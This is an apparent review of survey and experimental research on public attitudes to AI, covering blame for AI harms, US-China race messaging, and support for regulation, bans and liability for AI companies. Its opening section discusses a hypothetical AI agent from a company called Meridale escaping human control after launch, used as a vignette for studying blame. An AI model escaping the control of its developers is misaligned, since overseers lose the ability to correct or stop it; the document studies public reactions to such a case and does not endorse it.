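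### Knowingly building something uncontrollable

An AI company might argue that nobody could have controlled the system, and that people should only be blamed for what they can control. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar point about autonomous weapons. He compared blaming their programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care.

The opposite argument is that the company is responsible because it could control whether to build and release the system. Similarly, a zookeeper who opens a tiger's cage is responsible for doing so even though he can't decide whom the tiger attacks. The political scientist Henrik Skaug Sætra has argued along these lines that people are responsible when they choose to deploy systems they neither understand nor control. If the company's executives have warned in public that such systems may escape human control, they also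 can't claim that an escape was unforeseeable. Sparrow could reply that parents also know they won't control their adult children. But unlike a company that expects a real chance of disaster, most parents have good reason to expect that their children won't hurt anyone.

In a model by the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues, people blame someone more for an unintended harm if that person had a duty to prevent it and was able to. Nguyen and colleagues found that the model predicted fairly well how their jurors divided fault. When it ranked one party as more to blame than another, jurors gave that party at least as much fault as the other 84% of the time, compared with 58% if the shares were shuffled at random. Calling an AI uncontrollable implies that its maker couldn't prevent the harm once the system was running, but it leaves open whether the maker could have prevented it earlier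 by not releasing the system. Whether the description helps or hurts the company may therefore depend on whether people are thinking about the decision to release the system or what happened afterward.

Kneer and Christen tested something close to the zookeeper's choice on 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. A general sends an aircraft to bomb a factory, and the pilot instead kills a column of surrendering soldiers. Participants held the general more responsible when the pilot was an AI able to make its own decisions than when it was an experienced human, and the difference was moderate to fairly large in all three countries (0.58 to 0.73 standard deviations). They held the AI less responsible than the human pilot, so the average for pilot and general hardly changed. (One sentence in the discussion has the general escaping some blame by using an AI, but the results clearly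 go the other way.)

Lima and colleagues found that people want to punish a machine's supervisor less when the machine is autonomous. This may be compatible with Kneer and Christen's result about the general, because Lima and colleagues compared autonomous machines with supervised ones, while Kneer and Christen compared an autonomous machine with a human. People may think both that a supervisor with less control deserves less punishment and that it is worse to send a machine to do a soldier's job. *Hiding Behind Machines*, an experiment by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, is harder to reconcile with the result about the general. It measured actual punishment and found that people in charge were better able to avoid it when they delegated a task to a machine rather than a person.

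None of this shows that people blame a developer more for knowing about the danger. A 2008 study by Lagnado and Channon, which Carro and Lagnado cite, gives some indirect support. It found that people assign more blame for foreseeable actions than for unintentional ones. But a harm can be foreseeable to a company that never thought about it, so foreseeability is not quite the same as knowledge. Researchers could test the effect of knowledge by telling all participants that Meridale's agent escaped, while separately varying whether anyone could have stopped it and whether the company knew the risk before the launch. If the argument is right, support for a fine should be highest among participants who read that nobody could have stopped the agent and that Meridale had known this before the launch.

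## Race and threat messages about China

When American politicians and technology executives describe AI development as a race with China, they give the public a foreign rival to worry about, whereas other stories about AI blame a company or a machine. Researchers have mostly asked whether race messages make people want faster development or more military AI. They have seldom asked whether the messages make people dislike China, which needs separate study because people can want to beat a country without wanting to hurt it.

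### The Zhang and Dafoe experiment

The political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published an early experiment on this subject in January 2019 as part of a survey of American opinion on AI. They present it in the chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. According to the survey's *Methodology*, the polling firm YouGov interviewed 2,387 people and kept a sample of 2,000 that matched the population in gender, age, race and education.

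Everyone read that leading analysts saw an "AI arms race" beginning, in which the US and China were spending billions of dollars on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations and similar purposes. The control group read nothing else. Each of the other three groups also read one of these messages, which appear in full in the *Topline questionnaire*:

- The nationalist message argued that the government should invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo in which a National Security Council official compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb.
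- The war-risk message warned that both countries might deploy military AI they could not control, and that an accident could escalate to nuclear weapons. It quoted Elon Musk's view that national competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war.
- The common-humanity message contained the same warning, word for word, but ended with Stephen Hawking. He feared that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, though he thought researchers could also create AI for the good of the world.

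People then rated how much they agreed that the US should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this might make the arms race worse. They also rated how much they agreed that the US should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if the US had to give up some of its advantages.

| Group | Agree with investing | Disagree with investing | Agree with cooperating | Disagree with cooperating |
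|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 49.4% | 13.8% | 48.5% | 15.7% |
| Nationalist | 47.8% | 17.0% | 45.9% | 18.5% |
| War risk | 46.1% | 19.8% | 50.3% | 15.7% |
| Common humanity | 49.7% | 12.9% | 51.2% | 15.2% |

The nationalist message did not increase support for military AI. Zhang and Dafoe found only one significant effect, which was that the war-risk message reduced agreement with investing "by 27%". That figure is easy to misread, because the share of people who agreed fell by only about 3 percentage points. It seems to be the relative fall in the average answer, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). If people who answered "I don't know" count as average, the published percentages give

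(0.613 − 0.446) / 0.613 ≈ 0.27

On a scale from 1 to 5, the same change would lower the average from 3.61 to 3.45, or by less than 5%. In the *Executive summary*, Zhang and Dafoe write that the message "slightly decreases" support, which is a better description.

Even this small effect may be partly due to chance. A rough calculation from the same percentages gives a p-value of about 0.015, but there were three messages and two statements, so a Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold to about 0.008. Oddly, the common-humanity message had no effect on support for investing, though it contained the same warning about uncontrollable weapons. Musk's quotation may explain the difference, because he blamed competition between countries, whereas Hawking blamed AI in general and offered some hope.

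The failure of the nationalist message is less surprising because the control group had also read that China was investing billions in an arms race. The experiment therefore measured the added effect of a nationalist argument on people who had already read about the race. Measuring the effect of the race frame itself would require another group that read about military AI with no mention of China.

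### Why Zhang and Dafoe wanted to explain trade-offs

About half of the respondents agreed with each statement, and the correlation between the two answers was only −0.05. Knowing that someone wanted to cooperate with China said almost nothing about whether they also wanted more military AI. (Zhang and Dafoe add that 29% of those who favoured cooperation also favoured investment. With a correlation so close to zero, one would expect nearly half, so 29% may be the share of all respondents who agreed with both.)

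Zhang and Dafoe concluded that anyone warning the public about an arms race has to explain that investment in military AI makes cooperation less likely. People who hear only that an arms race is dangerous can support both talks with China and a larger military budget. Zhang and Dafoe suggested testing longer articles or videos that explain the trade-off. They found some encouragement in the war-risk group, whose members were more likely to treat the two policies as alternatives.

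This is a reasonable hypothesis, but none of the three messages tested it. Both statements also mentioned a cost, and many people agreed with both anyway. They may not have overlooked anything, because someone who thinks China will only negotiate with a strong opponent has good reason to support both policies and would probably reject the claim that one undermines the other.

There seems to be no published repeat of the experiment with current AI systems. The closest later study, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), varies policies instead of messages. In its conjoint experiment, people in seven countries judged proposed regulations with randomly varied features. They somewhat preferred international rules to national ones for AI in workplaces and policing. The preference was stronger for military AI, even though a race frame should be most persuasive there. However, people who want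 international rules in general may not accept a particular deal with China.

### Gallup's question about AI weapons

A 2025 survey seems to show a much larger effect. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that wants the US to win the technological competition with China, surveyed 3,128 American adults between 25 April and 5 May. According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons*, 39% supported developing AI-enabled weapons and 48% opposed it. When respondents were asked to suppose that other countries were developing such weapons, support rose to 53%, and strong support rose from 12% to 25%.

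Axios mentions no random assignment and describes people as changing their minds, so Gallup probably asked everyone both questions. The 14-point gap would be far too large to be due to chance even if each half of the sample had answered only one question. But people who answer two similar questions in a row can see what has changed, and may guess that their answer should change too.

Even with random assignment, the gap would not measure persuasion, because the two questions ask about different situations. A person can consistently think that the US shouldn't be the first to build such weapons but should build them if others do. A race message instead works by convincing people that others are already building them.

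This may explain why Gallup's result differs so much from Zhang and Dafoe's. Everyone in Zhang and Dafoe's earlier experiment had read that China was investing in military AI, and 49% of the control group wanted the US to invest more, which is closer to Gallup's 53% than to its 39%. Mentioning a rival might raise support enough that a nationalist argument adds little. This is only a guess, though, because the two surveys asked different questions several years apart.

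America's New Majority Project, a partisan polling group, used a similar before-and-after design to ask about AI in general. After considering the threat of China becoming the world leader, 33% of Americans preferred policies that would let the country develop AI as quickly as possible, which was apparently 14 points more than when first asked but still a minority. The poll has the same weaknesses as Gallup's survey.

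Pollsters could improve on both surveys fairly easily by asking each person only one question and randomly naming China, France or no country as the rival developing AI weapons. If naming China and naming France raised support equally, people would presumably be thinking about military balance. A larger effect for China would suggest that they also see China as more threatening, or that they dislike it.

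### How much Americans want to lead

In spring 2025, RAND, a policy research organisation, asked 2,000 Americans to rate from 0 to 10 how important it was for the US to be the world leader in AI. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 37% answered 10 and 72% answered at least 6. When asked how concerned they would be if China became the leader, 38% answered 10 and 72% answered at least 6. RAND concluded that the public gave a "resounding yes" to the idea that the US must win.

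Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) appears to show much less enthusiasm than RAND's survey. Of 3,488 adults surveyed between 22 and 28 June 2026, 43% thought it extremely or very important for the US to be the leader in developing AI, 34% thought it somewhat important, and 22% thought it not too or not at all important. Some of the contrast comes from how the two organisations grouped the answers. If "somewhat important" counts as support, Pew's total is 77%, slightly more than RAND's 72%. But in Pew's full results (Pew Research Center, 2026), only 22% called leadership extremely important, while 37% of RAND's respondents chose the top of its scale. Opinion may have cooled between the surveys, or people may be readier to pick a 10 than the word "extremely".

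Pew also asked which country was more advanced in AI, and 36% said China, 12% said the US, and a third were not sure. The groups more likely to think their country was behind were less eager for it to catch up.

| Group | Think China is more advanced | Think US leadership is extremely or very important |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 31% | 50% |
| Women | 41% | 36% |
| Republicans and those leaning Republican | 30% | 54% |
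| Democrats and those leaning Democratic | 43% | 34% |

Women and Democrats were more likely to think that China was ahead but cared less about American leadership. Within each group, the people who think China is ahead might be the keenest to overtake it, but Pew hasn't published that comparison. Still, the table suggests that warnings about falling behind will not make everyone want to race. Views on American leadership differed even more by age than by party, with 56% of people aged 65 and over saying it was extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30.

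Pessimism about the race is not new. When Zhang and Dafoe asked about each country separately, 46% rated American AI research above average or better, and 53% rated Chinese research that highly. According to Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025), only 15% of people in the Gallup survey were confident that the US would have the most advanced AI in ten years. In 1965, nearly half of Americans thought the US was ahead of Russia in space.

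### Safety first, but faster than China

Two polls from September 2026 seem to contradict each other. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports on a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. In it, 73% thought it more important for the US to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% thought it more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most of the 2,051 adults in a CBS/YouGov poll on 16 to 18 September thought the US must develop AI faster than China. The poll also found that Americans wanted to slow development, though not stop it.

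The overlap between these majorities must be considerable. If both polls describe the same public, and just over half want to outpace China, then at least

73% + 50% − 100% = 23%

of Americans put safety first and also want to develop AI faster than China. The true figure could be much higher.

Reuters and Ipsos made people choose between safety and staying ahead of China, whereas a question about China alone doesn't require anyone to give up safety. A voter can therefore support outpacing China in one poll and choose safety in the other without contradicting herself or changing her mind. If she rates safety 9 out of 10 and staying ahead of China 7 out of 10, she will say that the US should be faster than China, because 7 is a high score, and she will choose safety in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, because 9 is higher.

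Someone might also want American companies to slow down while staying ahead of China. These goals are most compatible for people who think the US has a large lead or that China would slow down too. They are harder to reconcile for the many Americans who believe China is already ahead, some of whom may not have noticed the conflict.

Other pollsters who forced people to choose have also found large majorities for caution. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that in a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, 8 in 10 preferred careful development and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) describes an April 2026 survey in which most voters wanted stricter rules even if the US might lose its lead. This question is a harder test of support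 for caution than Fox's because it mentions a possible downside of caution. It comes close to the trade-off that Zhang and Dafoe wanted campaigners to explain, although theirs was between military AI and cooperation.

However, the wording of some forced choices favours caution. Few people would oppose developing AI "safely and responsibly". The AI Policy Institute, which advocates a more cautious path, polled 1,040 Americans in June 2024, and 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible. But the careful option involved keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, according to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*. People could therefore have chosen it because they feared China.

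Americans also rate competition well below safety when they don't have to choose between them. In an AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). So Americans value beating China at AI, but a majority seems to value safety more.

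### Wanting to win and disliking China

The questions about AI leadership measure something like a desire to win. It would be a mistake to treat them as measures of hostility towards China, because a person can have either attitude without the other.

RAND tried to separate people's interest in AI from their feelings about China. People who said they knew more about AI thought American leadership more important, even after RAND controlled for sex, education and age, but they were no more or less worried about Chinese leadership. RAND inferred that this worry comes from broader views of competition with China rather than fears about AI. That is plausible, although people's self-reported familiarity with ChatGPT or self-driving cars isn't a good measure of how dangerous they think AI is. RAND also points out that DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in Apple's and Google's stores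 and that a third of American adults use TikTok. Many people who worry about the Chinese government's power apparently don't object to Chinese products.

In May 2026, the think tank American Compass (2026) asked 1,000 people whether 25 years of free trade and close economic ties with China had been good or bad for the US. Overall, 59% said good and 41% said bad, though most Republicans said bad. Third Way, an advocacy group looking for messages for Democratic candidates, reported in *Americans want to outperform China not fight it* (2026) that its focus groups responded best when speakers connected foreign policy with American manufacturing and technological leadership.

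Kerry McInerney, a researcher on race and AI ethics, thinks the language of the AI race is more harmful than such polls suggest. She followed US coverage in 2022 and 2023 through daily news alerts and argues that it revives old anti-Chinese prejudice in three ways. First, it presents the race as a clash between civilisations. For example, an American general said in July 2023 that the US had a moral compass because it was a "Judeo-Christian society", and that not everybody had one. Commentators have also traced China's supposed advantages to Confucius and a docile population. Presenting the two sides as different by nature makes cooperation seem hopeless.

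Second, McInerney links writing on AI to the "Yellow Peril", the fear in Europe and America that people from Asia would invade or dominate the West. Many Americans had a similar fear of Japanese industry in the 1980s, and she thinks that writers on AI have transferred it to China. Third, she argues that such language turns Chinese Americans into suspects, because it treats all Chinese people as agents of the Chinese state. In 1982, two men in Detroit beat Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draftsman, to death and blamed him for American job losses, which many people attributed to Japanese carmakers. McInerney also cites the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022, in which 88% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage.

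McInerney's close reading of articles establishes that this language exists and resembles older prejudice. But she chose articles she considered relevant and didn't count how often the language occurs, so her work can't show what share of AI coverage contains it. It also can't show how the language affects readers, who may ignore it or already agree with it. The historical cases are also open to other explanations. Chin's killers were angry about lost jobs in their own industry, which is a more personal grievance than a contest over chatbots. A programme to catch people spying for China would probably involve many people with ties to China even if the investigators were fair, so the 88% is hard to interpret without knowing how many innocent people they pursued.

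To test the argument, researchers could give everyone the same article about Chinese progress in AI and add the civilisational language for a random half. Afterwards, all participants would rate the Chinese government, people in China and Chinese Americans separately. If McInerney is right, the added language should lower the ratings of all three. If it lowered only the rating of the government, the article would have created a more ordinary political hostility. (Terror management theory would also predict colder feelings, but on weak evidence.)

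### Whether the public is just recognising a real rivalry

Another objection is that the US and China really are rivals and the public doesn't need headlines to notice. There is good evidence of the rivalry. In 2017 China's government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Wen Gao, who called AI a "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers" in the Communist Party's newspaper.

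The rivalry may be real even if the usual story about it is wrong. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that Americans misread China's priorities. The AI+ Initiative, China's most detailed national AI strategy, makes no mention of artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people). It focuses on spreading AI through ordinary industries. Some Chinese executives do want to build general intelligence, but they invest only a fraction of what Western companies do. (Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, focuses on catastrophic risks, so the magazine isn't a neutral judge of whether the US should hurry.)

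AI companies also have reasons to exaggerate the threat from China. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, reportedly told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety testing ran a website warning that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Companies have thus used the race story to argue for money and against regulation, but these examples don't show that the public believed it. The forced-choice polls suggest that most people don't accept its main conclusion.

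It is hard to tell from opinion polls whether people have recognized a threat or been persuaded of one, since most people learn about Chinese AI from the news. A third of Pew's respondents didn't know which country was ahead, so their views probably don't come from close study of the technology. But people may also have formed their opinion of China over other issues, such as trade or Taiwan, and then applied it to AI. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reports that nearly nine in ten Americans in the Gallup survey thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the US within 20 years. Someone could easily believe that without having read about a race.

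Existing views also help to explain who supports military AI. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the US, China and Taiwan. Support was highest among people who saw AI as beneficial, and also higher among those with hawkish views on foreign policy. The researchers were surprised to find that people who thought AI riskier supported its military use more. They suggest that some of these people see military AI as a necessity, because a dangerous technology is worse if only the enemy has it. Similarly, Huddy and colleagues found that after September 11, people who perceived more threat were more likely to favour military action. If Jungherr and colleagues are right, an extinction frame could increase support for an arms race among some readers, at least when they think a rival will build the technology anyway.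 The war-risk message in Zhang and Dafoe's experiment slightly reduced such support, perhaps because it presented the race itself as the danger.

### Export controls and attacks

In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 63% of voters thought it should be illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries like China, and 14% disagreed. Support was higher among Republicans (73%) than Democrats (59%). Half of voters wanted the US to use its advantage to enforce safety restrictions and testing that would prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, while 23% preferred to build such a system as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over China.

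The goal of stopping every country is precautionary, but the US might have to threaten or punish any country that refused. The poll didn't measure what enforcement voters would support. Some may have imagined inspections that every country accepts, and others sanctions. There seem to be no public polls on whether Americans would support attacking a rival's data centres to stop dangerous AI. Any such poll should measure perceived threat and anxiety separately, as Huddy and colleagues did.

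Export controls on chips are hard to classify as punitive because some supporters may want only to prevent a disaster, while others want to punish China. A pollster could ask supporters whether they would lift the controls if China accepted the same safety rules as American companies. The first group should be more willing to do so. Distrust would complicate the answers, because someone with no wish to punish China might still keep the controls if they expected it to cheat. America's New Majority Project found that 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI.

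### Opinion in China

Zhang and Dafoe planned to put similar questions to people in China, but most of the evidence on Chinese opinion concerns the US in general. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carter Center surveyed the Chinese public between April and June 2025. Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues report in *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* that only 17% saw the US as a friend, but a majority wanted their government to combine cooperation with containment. Americans surveyed by Zhang and Dafoe similarly supported both talks and weapons. Chinese respondents may hesitate to contradict their government, so the figures may understate disagreement with official policy.

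In a survey by Jungherr and colleagues, people in all nine countries, including China and the US, were least supportive of AI that could kill without human control. The Chinese and US governments could draw on this shared opinion if they ever negotiate limits on such weapons, though a person who opposes a weapon in a survey may still accept it after learning that the other side has built one.

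## Which penalties for AI companies the public supports

People who see AI as dangerous are more likely to want it regulated, slowed down or banned. Researchers have seldom asked whether they also want AI companies punished, so this is much less clear. Large majorities of Americans say that companies should be liable when people use their AI to do harm, but liability is not always a punishment.

### Choosing between proposals in seven countries

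For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They showed people pairs of proposed regulations and asked which one they preferred. The proposals varied randomly in purpose (protecting people from AI harms or promoting innovation), author (government authorities or technology firms) and reach (national or international). Each person compared nine pairs, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and read a short text about the benefits and risks before each set of three.

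People chose safety proposals 12.5 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. This understates their preference, because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of the pairs. When the purposes differed, the share who chose safety was roughly

50% + 12.5% / (2 × 0.57) ≈ 61%

That is a clear majority but not an overwhelming one. For comparison, people picked whichever proposal came first 56% of the time.

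The table shows how much more often people in each country chose safety over innovation, and government authorities over technology firms, in percentage points.

| Country | Agreement that AI requires regulation (1–7) | Safety over innovation | Government over firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | +22.2 | +5.2 |
| Germany | 5.30 | +21.0 | +5.7 |
| United States | 5.40 | +16.8 | +2.8 |
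| South Africa | 5.07 | +14.2 | −3.0 (not significant) |
| Brazil | 5.28 | +9.3 | −2.6 |
| India | 4.77 | +3.0 (not significant) | +1.6 (not significant) |
| China | 5.59 | +1.3 (not significant) | +10.5 |

Chinese respondents agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation, but they showed little preference for safety over innovation. People can want regulation because they think it will help the AI industry grow faster, so support for regulation does not always mean support for precaution, let alone punishment.

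People also rated each proposal from 1 to 7. The published estimates imply that the least popular combination, national rules written by technology firms to promote innovation, averaged about 4.5. The most popular, international rules written by governments for people's safety, averaged about 4.8. If many respondents had been hostile to AI companies, they would presumably have objected more strongly to letting those companies write the rules. The small gap is only fairly weak evidence against widespread hostility, because some people may have stayed near the middle of the scale when faced with 18 similar proposals, and others may be happy for firms to write the rules but want harsh penalties for any firm that breaks them.

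None of the proposals specified a fine, a criminal penalty or any other consequence for breaking the rules, so the experiment shows what people want regulation to achieve and who they want to write it, but not how severely they want it enforced.

### Whether people who fear AI want stricter rules

Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity preferred safety proposals more strongly than those who saw it as more of an opportunity. The preference was also stronger among people who found AI's consequences unpredictable and among those who expected AI to affect them badly. After controlling for age, education, income, country and several attitudes, people who saw AI as a risk also agreed more strongly that it requires regulation, by 0.63 points on the seven-point scale.

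Even so, perceived risk only weakly predicts whether a particular person wants regulation. The correlation between the two was 0.11, so each accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the other. People who found AI more unpredictable were slightly less likely to say that it requires regulation (a correlation of −0.07), even though they preferred safety more strongly when they had to choose. Perhaps they doubted that regulation would work. They also tended to trust their government less.

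People who prefer safety don't necessarily want strict rules, because a safety rule could be anything from a warning label to a ban. A German survey from June 2023, when the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal, came closer to measuring strictness. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed the survey's telephone interviews with 1,506 people using a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how people's answers to different questions depend on one another.

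According to the model, 48% of respondents in Germany who strongly agreed that they feared AI would become uncontrollable thought the EU rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. But fear was almost unrelated to whether people wanted any legal requirements for AI. About 90% of the whole sample wanted some, and the published probabilities imply roughly 91% among the most fearful and 88% among the least fearful.

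Only about 23% of respondents had heard of the EU regulation, however, so many of those who called it too weak were probably expressing general unease about AI rather than a considered view of the law. "Not strict enough" could also mean that the law requires too few tests, bans too few uses or sets penalties too low, and only the last would suggest a wish to punish.

### Slowdowns, bans and trust in companies

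American data from the same summer make it possible to compare fear of AI with distrust of the companies that build it. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, used the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which questioned 1,099 adults between May and July 2023. They measured support for two kinds of government action:

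- A slowdown, through public campaigns or through regulation.
- Bans on AI smarter than humans, on data centres large enough to train such AI, and on sentient AI.

On scales from 1 to 7, average support was 4.79 for a slowdown and 4.71 for the bans. The next table shows how many standard deviations support changes when one attitude rises by one standard deviation and demographics and the other attitudes stay the same.

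| Attitude | Support for a slowdown | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk from AI | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in government | +0.16 | +0.12 |

Perceived risk was by far the best predictor of support for bans. Respondents who scored one standard deviation higher on the risk scale, or about 1.6 points, rated their support for bans nearly one point higher on average.

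Among people who saw the same amount of risk from AI, Bullock and colleagues found that those who distrusted AI companies were no more likely to support bans and only slightly more likely to support a slowdown. This suggests that people support bans mostly out of fear, rather than dislike of the companies. But distrust may be one reason people see AI as risky, in which case comparing people who perceive the same risk hides part of the effect of distrust. When the researchers left perceived risk out of the model, distrust was associated with somewhat more support for bans.

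Distrust of AI companies may have more to do with which measures people support than with whether they support regulation at all. Regulation in general need not hurt a company, but a slowdown probably would. In the seven-country survey, Lundgren and Tallberg found that trust in technology companies was almost unrelated to whether people thought AI requires regulation. It was more closely related to who they thought should write the rules, and people with little trust in these companies had a stronger preference for government authority.

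Distrust might matter even more for penalties. Bullock and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Harring, which found that people who distrusted commercial actors were more supportive of punitive policies to protect the environment. Bullock and colleagues did not test for a similar link with AI. They describe the bans as "stronger" regulation than a slowdown, but their survey's statements about bans did not include penalties for breaking them.

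The survey also can't show which danger people had in mind, because its measure of perceived risk averages responses to four statements. On average, respondents slightly disagreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction (3.86 out of 7) but agreed that it may be harmful to future generations (5.07). Someone worried about job losses or surveillance could score high on this measure without believing that AI will cause extinction.

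### Why these correlations do not show that frames work

A frightening article may increase support for bans by making AI seem riskier, but people could instead see AI as riskier because they already support bans. Huddy and colleagues' survey after September 11 has the same ambiguity about which opinion came first. A general dislike of new technology could also lead to both opinions.

Some of the correlation may also come from people who tend to agree with whatever statement they read. Agreeing with any of the four statements about risk meant being more alarmed, and agreeing with any of the three about bans meant being more restrictive. This is less of a problem for the slowdown measure, which included one statement against regulation. That could partly explain why perceived risk predicted support for bans better than support for a slowdown.

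The German analysis shows how hard it is to tell cause from effect. Cremaschi and colleagues write that opinions of the EU rules are "overwhelmingly driven by" fear of losing control over AI, which accounts for 87.7% of their variation in the model. But they also list the view that regulation is too weak as a driver of this fear, accounting for 28.6% of its variation. Both percentages measure how well one answer predicts the other. Because the survey interviewed everyone only once, it can't show whether fear leads people to judge the rules weak or hearing that the rules are weak makes people afraid.

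A correlation can change sign depending on whom researchers compare. Bullock and colleagues conclude that people with more trust in government favour regulation. But before they adjusted for other attitudes, people who trusted governments more were less likely to support a slowdown (a correlation of −0.28). The relationship is positive only in their statistical model, which compares people with the same trust in AI companies and AI technology. People who trust governments usually trust the companies and the technology too, and people with that trust are less likely to support a slowdown. Neither result shows what would happen if the government became more trustworthy.

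Even if perceived risk does cause support for bans, a single frame would probably have a small effect. Suppose that an extinction article raises perceived risk by 0.2 standard deviations and that the whole relationship in the table is causal. Support for bans has a standard deviation of 1.63, so it would rise by

0.2 × 0.59 × 1.63 ≈ 0.19 points

on the seven-point scale. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test causes with these data, and they call for experiments.

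### An experiment on AI's electricity use

A few experiments have tested whether messages about AI change support for regulation. In one by Heinrich and Witko, which Bullock and colleagues cite, a message about AI replacing jobs increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) analysed answers from 2,142 Americans recruited through Prolific. Some participants read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Others read that AI could greatly reduce buildings' energy use, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then answered questions on scales from −100 to 100.

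| Statement | Effect of the positive message | Effect of the negative message |
|---|---|---|
| AI will affect the environment positively | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI companies should face stricter environmental regulation | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| The government should support AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |

According to the paper's abstract, the positive message lowered support for regulation, but this result was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.069). The increase in support after the negative message was significant (p = 0.027). Both p-values are one-sided, so they count only differences in the predicted direction and are half as large as the usual two-sided values. Brodeur and colleagues had preregistered their predictions, so one-sided tests are legitimate. However, they had ten main hypotheses, and neither result would be significant after a Bonferroni correction.

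The evidence looks much stronger when the two messages are compared with each other rather than with the control group. Support for regulation differed between them by about 9.7 points. If the five groups (two versions of each message and the control group) were about equal in size, the standard error of this difference was roughly 2.3 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. This is close to a framing effect in the strict sense, but the positive message was about technology for buildings and the negative one was mainly about chatbots and search, so some readers may have responded to the technology rather than the tone.

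The two messages changed beliefs far more than policy preferences, leaving people about 50 points apart on whether AI is good for the environment but only about 10 points apart on regulation. The control group already favoured stricter rules, with an average of 41.7. Many people apparently wanted stricter rules whether or not they thought AI was bad for the environment.

The negative message also lowered expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points, so a warning about electricity can make people more pessimistic about AI more broadly. But Brodeur and colleagues did not measure hostility towards AI companies or support for penalties. Their negative message mentioned ChatGPT without accusing anyone of wrongdoing, and stricter environmental regulation is a precaution rather than a penalty.

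### What the liability polls measured

Polls about liability come closer to measuring support for punishment. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received a recorded call in which an AI imitation of President Biden told them not to vote in the Democratic primary. *Poll*, a press release from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), reports how 1,103 American voters answered questions about such cases on 12 February 2024. One question was about ElevenLabs, the company whose model someone had used to make the call.

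| Whom voters would hold liable | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Companies whose AI models people use to create fake political content | 84% | 4% |
| The same companies, through a new law | 70% | 13% |
| A company whose AI model helped someone create a virus | 67% | 13% |
| ElevenLabs, for the Biden call | 66% | 14% |

These majorities are large, but the wording affected their size. Support was 18 points lower for ElevenLabs than for companies in general. One might expect the opposite from appraisal theory, since naming a culprit should make people angrier. Few voters may have heard of ElevenLabs, or a real case may have reminded them that someone else had placed the call.

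The press release is also careless with its own figures. It opens by claiming that more than 80% of voters would hold ElevenLabs liable, then gives 66% further down. It describes the 13% in the virus question first as people who would hold only the individual liable and later as people who would not hold the company liable. (The stated margin of error, 4.6 percentage points, is what one would expect from about 450 people chosen purely at random. The pollsters probably had to weight some answers heavily to make the sample resemble the electorate.)

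Daniel Colson founded AIPI to advocate AI oversight that reduces catastrophic risks. Its stated mission is to show that the public has valid concerns about AI, and it hopes to use public opinion to pressure lawmakers. These aims are a reason to look closely at its survey questions, though they don't make the answers false. For example, after hearing about OpenAI's research on bioterrorism, 66% of respondents said that powerful AI models present a risk and should be tested and contained, while 6% said that they are not risky and should be widely available. Respondents who thought the models were risky but should still be available had no suitable answer.

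The word "liable" covers both compensation and punishment, so voters' answers don't show which of the two they wanted. Voters also didn't have to consider possible drawbacks, such as companies withdrawing useful tools because they can't prevent every misuse.

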